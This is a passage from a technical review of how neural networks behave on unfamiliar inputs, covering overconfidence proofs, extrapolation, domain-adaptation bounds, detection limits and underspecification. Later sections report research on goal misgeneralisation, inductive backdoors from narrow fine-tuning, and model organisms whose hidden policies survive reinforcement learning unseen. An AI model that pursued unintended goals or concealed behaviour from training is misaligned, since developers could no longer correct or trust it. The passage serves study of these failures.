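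1. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the score of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The margin between the top class and any other class therefore grows in proportion to α, apart from a constant.
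3. The softmax turns a growing margin into a probability that approaches 100%.

The proof requires only that no two classes have the same v in any region, and trained networks almost certainly meet this condition.

If the constants cancel in a two-class classifier and the margin is 0.5 at distance 1, the probability of the top class is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁵), or 62%. At distance 10 the margin is 5 and the probability is 99.3%, and at distance 20 the probability is 99.995%. The increase comes entirely from the distance, and the input resembles the class no more closely than it did at distance 1.

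Dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but dividing by 10 would only move the point at which the classifier reaches 99.3% confidence from distance 10 to distance 100. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the classifier is highly confident on inputs far from the data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which don't have this problem. The networks' scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so every score is close to zero far from the data, and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

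The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels have minimum and maximum values. To measure how much scaling was needed, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied their pixel values until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three sets of colour images. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid, so the researchers also moved the pixel values back into the permitted range. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. High confidence on noise can therefore occur among valid images, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it there.

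They then tried to remove the problem by penalising confident answers on noise images during training. This raised the median factor for the digit network to about 3 × 10¹⁵ but left it at 9.9 for the network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. No training of this kind can remove the problem entirely while the network remains piecewise linear.

A later remedy, from *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024), adds an extra class that stands for "unfamiliar". The scores of the ordinary classes depend linearly on the network's internal features, while the score of the extra class depends on the squares of those features, with positive weights. Suppose that, with a single feature g, the top ordinary class scores 5g and the extra class scores 0.1g² − 5. At g = 2 the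 ordinary class scores higher, with 10 against −4.6. At g = 100 the extra class scores higher, with 995 against 500, and the gap keeps growing as g increases.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine inputs as familiar, standard networks also accepted at least 99% of noise inputs scaled up by a factor of 10,000, while Rashid and colleagues' networks accepted none. When tested instead on ordinary pictures and noise images, their CIFAR-100 network still accepted 26%, compared with 77% for a standard one. The proof covers only inputs extremely far from the training data, so performance on unfamiliar pictures depends on the 300,000 miscellaneous images they used to train the extra class.

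They also observe that the theorem doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the internal features to a standard size, because their scores stay bounded. Transformers, including GPT-3, generally contain such a step. A network with bounded scores can still be very confident in a wrong answer. For example, a margin limit of 10 allows confidence of up to 99.995% in a two-class problem.

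### Straight lines outside the training range

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, but not how soon or with what slope. Xu and colleagues found that networks that predict a number become linear almost as soon as an input leaves the range of the training data. Straight lines fitted to the predictions beyond that range accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that a two-layer network's departure from a straight line shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

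This determines which targets such a network can extrapolate. Suppose it learns y = x² from inputs between −1 and 1, and continues beyond 1 in a straight line with slope 2, the curve's slope at x = 1. At x = 10 it predicts 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, but the right answer is 100. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They succeeded with linear functions and, given suitable training settings, with the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every line from the origin.

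A network can extrapolate even a linear target wrongly if its training data leaves out some directions from the origin. If all the training inputs are positive and the target is y = x, a single ReLU fits them perfectly but outputs 0 for every negative input. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network learns a linear target everywhere if its training distribution covers every direction and there are enough examples. In their experiments, the errors were much larger when they kept one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign. They connect this to shortcut features. If the training images show camels only in deserts, the data doesn't cover the direction that combines a camel with a meadow.

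Replacing the ReLU changes how a network extrapolates. Networks built from tanh, an S-shaped function, flatten out, and they extrapolate tanh-shaped targets well if the training range is wide enough. But choosing a component that matches the target is not always enough. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, found that networks built from a component called "snake", which computes x + sin²(ax), consistently failed to continue a repeating signal. In the simplest test, a network with a single snake unit had to learn a snake signal with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Although the network could represent this signal exactly, gradient descent found the correct value in only a small minority of runs and settled on nearby values in the rest.

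A network can extrapolate better if the designer knows the task well enough to build part of the solution into it. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town can be found by adding the shortest distance to each neighbouring town to the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest total. If taking the minimum is built into the network, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way could predict shortest paths on maps that were larger than the training maps and had different road lengths. This method is hard to apply to tasks such as recognising a horse in infrared, because nobody knows a comparable formula for them.

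### A bound on the error after a shift

Another branch of theory doesn't ask which function a network learns, and instead limits how badly any classifier can do when the data change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h that comes from some set of possible classifiers H. Its developers have labelled data from a source distribution S and want to use it on a target distribution T. For tasks with two classes, they proved that

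ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on the source and the target. Suppose developers train a classifier on book reviews to tell positive from negative, then use it on reviews of clothing.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε_S(h) | The classifier's error on book reviews | 0.03 |
| ½ d(S, T) | The largest change, from books to clothing, in how often two classifiers in H disagree | 0.20 |
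| λ | The error on books plus the error on clothing of the one classifier in H that minimises this sum | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **The most that the error on clothing reviews can be** | **0.25** |

To see why the sum holds, let h* be the classifier that does best on both kinds of review, and suppose it errs on 1% of each. Since h errs on 3% of book reviews, h and h* can disagree on at most 3% + 1% = 4% of them. Moving to clothing reviews can raise their disagreement rate by at most 20 points, to at most 24%. When h is wrong about a clothing review, either it disagrees with h* or h* is also wrong, so h errs on at most 24% + 1% = 25% of clothing reviews.

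Developers can estimate the middle term of the bound without labels from the target. They train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the more easily it succeeds, the further apart the two distributions are. Ben-David and colleagues found that this estimate correlated well with the actual loss from training on one type of Amazon review and testing on another.

As a number, the bound is usually too loose to use. Its middle term depends on the two classifiers in H whose disagreement changes most, and these may have nothing to do with h. For some pairs of product types, the estimated distance alone was above one half, which is a worse error rate than guessing would give. The full version of the bound also includes a correction for having only finite samples:

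4 √[ (2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ]

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, D measures the complexity of H, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The review classifiers had D = 1,601. With δ = 0.05 and m = 5,000, close to the amount of data available, the correction is 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Measuring the last term, λ, requires labelled target data, and a developer with enough of that data could train on it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually intractable to compute and makes the bound very conservative in many cases. Developers therefore tend to assume that λ is small, meaning that some single classifier works well on both distributions.

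The methods that the bound inspired can make this assumption fail. Some try to shrink the middle term by training a network to produce features that look alike for source and target inputs. A network that gave every input identical features would reduce that term to zero, but no classifier could then tell the classes apart. If the two classes were equally common, the best classifier would err on half of each distribution, and λ would be 1. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that such methods implicitly change λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that bringing the two distributions closer can be insufficient if no classifier has a low error on both.

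### When detecting unfamiliar inputs is impossible

If a classifier can't be trusted outside its training distribution, a detector could flag inputs that come from elsewhere, but its developers only have examples of familiar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when these examples are enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as its training sample grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They proved that out-of-distribution detection has no guarantee of this kind that holds for all distributions, whereas ordinary classification does.

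One obstacle to detecting unfamiliar inputs is that some look the same as familiar ones. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones fall in a region where the detector cannot distinguish them, so it must accept or flag everything there. If 1% of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, accepting everything in the region causes errors on 0.5% of all inputs, and flagging everything there causes errors on 9.9%. If half of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, accepting causes errors on 25% and flagging on only 5%. The better rule depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the detector cannot learn from training data that contain only familiar inputs.

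Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A finite training set always leaves gaps between examples, and an input in a gap could be either an unfamiliar one or a familiar one that the sample missed. For detectors based on fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a guarantee that depends on covering them has no practical value. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one.

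More favourable results need assumptions about how the two distributions are arranged. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition by letting the required number of examples depend on the distributions. Even under this weaker definition, the absence of overlap is not enough, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. Other assumptions do make detection learnable:

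| Assumption | Is detection learnable if the sample size can depend on the distributions? | Is it learnable with one sample size for all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same limit |
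| No overlap, and the familiar inputs have a density and fill a convex region | Yes | No |

If every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it mistakenly flags fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the region where familiar inputs lie.

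Whether there is a gap depends on the inputs and on how the network embeds them, as with the distance threshold for prototypical networks. Fang and colleagues expect detection to be learnable for images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have such favourable properties. If so, a detector that scores well on one benchmark may not score well on another. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting any detector to work universally.

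### What theory offers few-shot learners

Few-shot learners have labelled examples of the new task, which should help with some of these problems. Ben-David and colleagues analysed how much a few such examples help when a developer trains on a weighted mixture, with weight α on the error for labelled target examples and 1 − α on the error for source examples. In a setting modelled on their review data, 3,130 labelled target examples are enough to make the source data useless, no matter how many source examples there are. With five target examples and 100,000 source examples, the best α under their formula is about 0.0003, so the classifier depends almost entirely on the source data, and the bound still includes nearly the whole penalty for the difference between the two distributions.

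This analysis doesn't assume that the learner has practised learning from small samples. Matching networks and MAML do practise this, and guarantees for such learners need the additional assumption that tasks themselves come from a probability distribution, 𝒯. Each training task and each task in use is a random draw from 𝒯. If there are enough training tasks, a learner with low average loss on them will also have low average loss on new tasks from 𝒯. The argument is the same as for ordinary classification, with whole tasks in place of single examples.

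Such guarantees can be reasonably tight. Suppose a developer tests a finished learner on 1,000 new tasks, each drawn independently from 𝒯. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the measured accuracy has at least a 95% chance of being within 4.3 percentage points of the average over all of 𝒯. This result depends on the tasks being independent. A benchmark with 20 held-out classes can generate 15,504 different five-way problems, but they all reuse the same 20 classes, so they provide far less evidence about new classes than 15,504 independent tasks would.

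The assumption about 𝒯 moves the problem of distribution shift from inputs to tasks. If all the training tasks involve telling animals apart in daytime photographs, a task with infrared images lies outside the support of 𝒯, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Training then leaves the learner's embedding or starting weights as unconstrained as the rule f(x) at x = 10. An average over tasks, like an average over inputs, can also hide uneven performance, so the error can rise even inside the support if the mix of tasks changes.

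The user can still test whether the learner is failing on the new task by holding back some of the support examples. Fine-tuning on the rest may help, but the guarantee doesn't determine how many examples that would take.

### Is every new input an extrapolation?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that nearly every new input lies outside the training data on a common definition, whereas the results so far treat such inputs as exceptional. On this definition, an input counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training examples, the set of all their weighted averages, and as extrapolation otherwise. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle.

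In high dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data, because being extreme in a single direction is enough to put it outside. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 independent numbers and there are 1,000 training examples. Each number in a new input has a 99.8% chance of falling between the smallest and largest training values, but the chance that all 1,000 do is 13.5%. The chance of falling inside the hull is lower still, because the hull is smaller than the box formed by these ranges. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that the training set needs roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples before new points tend to fall inside the hull. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion examples.

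They found the same pattern in the features of a network trained on ImageNet. With 10 of its 512 features, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, compared with 26% for 20 features and 1% for 30. They conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure, since such networks classify test images well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had also noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even without distribution shift. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) found the hull uninformative when there are more dimensions than examples, because almost every new point then falls outside it.

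A test image outside the hull can still be in-distribution, because the hull depends on the particular training sample, while the support depends on the distribution that the sample came from. For example, a new daytime photograph of a horse can lie outside the hull of the training photographs but well inside the support. An input can also be inside the hull but outside the support. For a network trained only on the inputs 0 and 1, 0.5 is such an input, and it is where the networks' answers diverged in the experiment described earlier.

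Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that whether a point lies inside the hull depends on the coordinates. On a circle, the point at 45° is midway between the points at 0° and 90° when measured by angle, but it lies off the straight line that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on digits and photographs and compressed the 128 features of their last hidden layer. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve accuracy, and most test images fell inside the hull in this compressed space. The more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

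Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They applied eight dimension-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but in the resulting two-dimensional pictures many appeared to be surrounded by others. Compression can therefore create the appearance of interpolation. This criticism applies less to Bonnasse-Gahot's method because it includes a check that the compressed features still support the same classifications, but that check doesn't show that compression preserves the points' positions relative to the hull.

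Both sides agree that the convex hull of the training data is the wrong thing to measure. Bonnasse-Gahot found that a test image's closeness to individual training images was a better predictor of whether a network would classify it correctly than its position inside or outside the hull. That fits the detection results, where a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs made the problem solvable. It also means that whether an input is "far from the training data" depends on the space in which distance is measured.

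### What theorems about idealised networks leave open

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs far from the origin. An infrared photograph of a horse may be no further from the origin than a daytime photograph, because their pixel values lie in the same range, so the theorem does not establish how confident a network will be about it. Xu and colleagues' proof is also limited, because it covers only two-layer networks of infinite width, trained in infinitely small steps. They confirmed the linear pattern in finite networks of various depths and widths, but on simple mathematical functions. A large transformer differs from these networks in design, and its training data are far more varied.

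The impossibility results have the opposite limitation of covering too many cases. A proof that no detector works for every pair of distributions doesn't rule out one that works for every pair its users meet. To find out whether theirs does, users would need information about the unfamiliar inputs, which they lack. If the pretraining data are private, they can't check a theorem's assumptions about the familiar inputs either.

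Experiments are therefore needed to find out which of the many functions that fit the training data a real network has learned. Some results differ from what the theory of ReLU networks would suggest. For example, trained networks' predictions on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a constant instead of growing more extreme.

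## Experiments on how trained networks respond to unfamiliar inputs

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on photographs, faces, skin images and product reviews, then changed one thing about the inputs and recorded what happened. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended to move towards a constant answer.

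### Drift towards a constant guess

The constant is usually close to the best guess a network could make without any information about the input. Kang and colleagues call this the optimal constant solution. It is the single output f that minimises the average loss L over the N training labels yᵢ:

f* = the f with the smallest (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

They tested three losses, each with its own best constant guess.

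| Loss | What the network predicts | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | How common each class is in the training labels |
| Mean squared error | A number, here the reward for each possible action | The average of the training values |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A number and a margin of uncertainty | The average, with a wide margin |

The experiments covered eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. The shifts included blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from another country. A network's predictions were generally closer to the constant when a separate classifier could more easily tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs.

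The text result is weaker evidence than the image results. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift toward a constant output to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. The weights responded mainly to a few directions that the features of training images shared. The features of a rotated or noisy image pointed partly in other directions, so each layer passed on less of the signal. By the last layers, the biases mostly determined the output, and on their own they produced an output close to the best single guess for all inputs.

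Suppose 80% of a classifier's training pictures show horses and 20% show tigers. The biases alone then favour "horse" by a margin of ln 4, or about 1.4. A clear photograph of a tiger lowers the margin by 5, and the classifier gives "tiger" a probability of 97%. If an infrared image of the same tiger lowers it by only 0.5, the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 71%, close to the 80% it would give with no picture.

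Whether the constant guess is cautious depends on the training labels. If 99% of the training scans are healthy, the best constant guess is "healthy" with 99% confidence. Kang and colleagues showed how developers can choose a safer default. In one test, a system earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. Networks that predicted these rewards abstained more often as the inputs moved further from the training data, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

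Two of their tests did not fit the pattern. In one, images of digits that the researchers had altered to fool a classifier produced larger internal features than ordinary digits did, and predictions further from the constant. In the other, a network that estimated people's ages gave predictions closer to the constant when the photos of faces were blurred, but predicted higher ages when the photos were speckled with noise. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

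Fine-tuning can influence how language models respond to unfamiliar inputs. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 2023 model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were all B or C, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C. In a trivia experiment, they labelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. The same number of "I don't know" labels had no such effect when they weren't assigned specifically to unfamiliar questions.

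### How this fits with growing confidence

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain as its input is multiplied by ever larger numbers. This is compatible with the drift towards a constant, which appears under different changes to the input. Rotating or blurring an image changes its pattern but leaves its pixel values in the usual range. Kang and colleagues' own proof, for simplified ReLU networks, assumes that inputs have a length of at most 1.

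Both results can hold for the same network. Suppose the margin between two classes is 5 for a familiar image and 0.05 for an unfamiliar one of similar brightness. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 also multiplies the margin by 100. The network therefore splits its prediction almost evenly between the two classes for the unfamiliar image at normal brightness, and the image would have to be 100 times as bright to reach a margin of 5. Neither result rules out confident errors on valid images, and Hein and colleagues found many such errors on images of noise.

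In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) reconcile the results by distinguishing between types of output. Probabilities can't grow without limit, and normalisation layers keep internal features bounded, so they restrict the claim of divergence to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation. This explains why numerical predictions can diverge, but not how confident a classifier will be, since bounded scores still allow near-certainty. Kang and colleagues also found similar trends with and without normalisation, so the drift doesn't require it.

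In one experiment, Rocha and colleagues trained a small network to compute x² on inputs between −3 and 3. The network used GELU, an activation function that is common in transformers and resembles a smoothed ReLU. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000. They argue that predictions that drift to a constant can be more dangerous than extreme ones, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion.

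How a user encodes the input can also determine whether a model extrapolates. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) tests how well models continue a sine wave beyond the range they were given. A plain network had an error of 155.9%, and TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model used zero-shot, had 8.9%. Adding inputs that encode position within a repeating cycle lowered TimesFM's error to 1.0%. Similar inputs lowered the error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, from 226.2% to 0.1%. Neither model's weights changed. The added inputs take the same values in every cycle, so a point outside the original range resembles points inside it, but the user has to know or guess that the signal repeats.

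### Same test score, different behaviour

Two networks can agree on almost every familiar input but differ on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers then can't use the held-out data to choose between these models, even if only some of them have learned the intended rule.

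D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two cases in which a model can learn a shortcut. In one, the shortcut improves the test score. For example, doctors had drawn surgical ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier trained on the images relied heavily on the ink. In the other, the shortcut and the intended rule work equally well, and something arbitrary can decide which one the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues connect this second case to what Geirhos and colleagues described in 2020 as shortcut learning.

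To isolate the effect of arbitrary training choices, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model from a single pretrained starting point. They tested both groups on heavily corrupted images and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

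| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Larger pretrained model: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied about 20 times as much between ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images as on ordinary images. A copy two standard deviations above the mean would classify 24.5% of pixelated images correctly, compared with 14.9% for a copy two standard deviations below. Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted which copies would do well on corrupted ones. Large-scale pretraining raised accuracy throughout but did not remove the variation.

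The random seed explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy, however. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, and most of that drop occurred in every copy. The experiment shows that an ordinary test can't identify the most robust copy, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell so far in all of them.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They compared ten versions that differed only in how fine-tuning began. Performance varied more between versions on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) on four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

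More recent language models are also sensitive to changes that don't affect the correct answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that rephrasing the sentence templates lowered accuracy on one language task from 98% to 71%, and changing the language lowered it to 83%. On another task, longer prompts lowered accuracy only from 97% to 96%. These drops don't show what the model had relied on. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tests for a specific shortcut, in which a model associates the grammatical pattern of a sentence with a subject area, and reports evidence of it in OLMo-2-7B, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o.

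### Training data that fit two rules

Researchers can study the choice between rules more directly by deliberately making the training data ambiguous. For example, a program trained to accept or reject strings of brackets could check that there are as many opening as closing brackets, or that the brackets nest properly. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(((", but only the counting rule accepts ")(". If the training set omits strings like ")(", both rules fit it equally well.

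*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes an experiment in which the training data fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical one. LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers learned different rules depending on the random seed and training settings. A network's design can therefore determine which rule it learns from ambiguous data, though not every design does.

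A network may also learn neither of the rules its designers had in mind. A 2025 experiment used two multiplication tables for the same 120 abstract symbols. The tables agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 possible pairs, and the researchers trained small networks on only those pairs. Of 100 networks with different starting weights, about 4 learned the first table in full and about 6 learned the second. The other 90 or so learned the training pairs but learned neither table in full.

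In an experiment with 10,000 networks and smaller tables of 24 symbols, 6.5% of the networks learned one table, 0.5% learned the other and 93% learned neither. Networks that learned the more popular table tended to have smaller weights and lower scores on a measure of complexity, which suggests a bias toward simpler solutions. But many networks with equally low complexity scores learned neither table. The researchers also slightly changed the weights at different points in training and found that a network's eventual outcome became stable well before it showed in the test results.

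Researchers fine-tuned Qwen language models on prompts that all had the tag "lang: English", paired with English answers written by another model. The data fit both "follow the tag" and "always write in English". The Qwen models had followed the tag before fine-tuning, but afterwards they answered in English even when the tag asked for Spanish. They still kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge.

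The outcome depended on small details. When the researchers swapped the two languages and trained the model only on Spanish, it still followed a tag that asked for English. It also followed a new Spanish tag after training on a mixture of English, French and German tags, presumably because it could not predict the training answers without using the tags. A mixture of English, British English and Scottish English did not have this effect. Training a model to mention plants on request made it mention plants when asked for animals, but training it to mention elephants did not carry over to requests for cats. The researchers tried several explanations, but none covered all the results.

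Behaviour learned in training can also fail to carry over to other prompts where developers want it. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes models built to contain several policies that each behave differently on different kinds of prompt. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, favoured the policies that earned the most reward on the training prompts. A developer could therefore see the desired behaviour in training even though the model's behaviour on other prompts had not changed. The researchers built these policies in, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not that ordinary training creates it.

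### Keeping a skill and pursuing the wrong goal

When training leaves an agent's goal ambiguous, the agent can remain skilful but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

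The agent had no trouble with the obstacles, and the reward was correct throughout. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent scores badly in a new environment because it capably pursues a goal its developers did not intend. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or acts at random.

One study tested whether an agent's path was better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by arbitrary rules for which move to make in each position. In a small grid world, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The path of an agent that had memorised its moves, and got lost from a new starting point, had a probability of about 7%. Both agents missed the goal, so their scores alone would not have distinguished them. The calculation needs a list of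 possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The two failures call for different remedies and carry different risks. More practice on the original levels could help an agent that falls into pits, but it would only make the CoinRun agent better at reaching the wrong place. The CoinRun agent would also score well on a test of whether it can cross a level without dying. Langosco and colleagues add that incompetence leads to accidents, while an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach much worse outcomes.

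Other games produced other substitutes for the intended goal:

- **Maze with cheese:** The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the corner.
- **Maze with a yellow line:** The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had favoured colour over shape.
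- **Keys and chests:** Only opening chests earned a reward, but keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect ones it didn't need.

Whether the agent learned the "wrong" goal depends on what the developers meant. Training with the yellow line did not settle whether colour or shape mattered, so an agent that chose the red line would have been just as consistent with its rewards.

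Different parts of one agent can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. The agent was trained using an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor kept going right through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. "Go right" therefore describes the actor's behaviour better than "go to the wall" or "get the coin".

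More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 replication, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could then find them anywhere. But 2% can still be many examples. Of the 100,000 training levels used in *CoinRun*, a 2023 follow-up, 2% would be 2,000, far more than the handful in a few-shot support set. *CoinRun* also reports that an agent behaved correctly when it kept learning in the changed levels without any reward information there. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' original agent, it had access to the new situation.

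### Side effects of training in larger models

Later work on language models has examined how training one trait affects others. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* reports that fine-tuning on a very narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour in situations far removed from those examples. In the best-known case, training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on many unrelated topics.

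Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects systematically in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They tried to strengthen each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, in models with 9 billion to 120 billion parameters, then tested for changes in all the others. The average side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

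The side effects of fine-tuning were fairly similar across models, with a correlation of 0.71 between one model's side effects and those of the others. Forecasts that Claude Opus 5.5 made without seeing the results had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the actual side effects. A developer can therefore learn more by running the same training on another model than by asking a strong model to predict the outcome. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so they can't separate the effect of a trait from random variation between runs. The earlier experiments with random seeds suggest this variation could matter.

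### From cause to frequency

These experiments can establish causes because the researchers control what changes. If 50 networks differ only in their random seed, the seed must cause the systematic differences between them. If moving the coin in a few training levels changes where the agent goes, the lack of variety in the original levels helped cause the failure.

The experimenters' control over the inputs also makes these experiments a poor guide to how often systems fail in use. The overall failure rate depends on the mix of familiar and shifted inputs, which the experimenters choose, and they often pick shifts they expect to expose a problem. The failure rate on shifted inputs alone may also differ in use, because one new camera or one misplaced coin is not a random sample of the changes a system will encounter.

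## Experiments on learning from examples in the prompt when the task is new

Nobody has a full list of the tasks in the web text used to pretrain a model, so it is hard to tell whether the model learns a new task from the examples in a prompt or only recognises a familiar one. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. Because the researchers know which tasks the training covered, they can write prompts for tasks it left out.

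### Learning linear functions from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers on prompts of the form

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query

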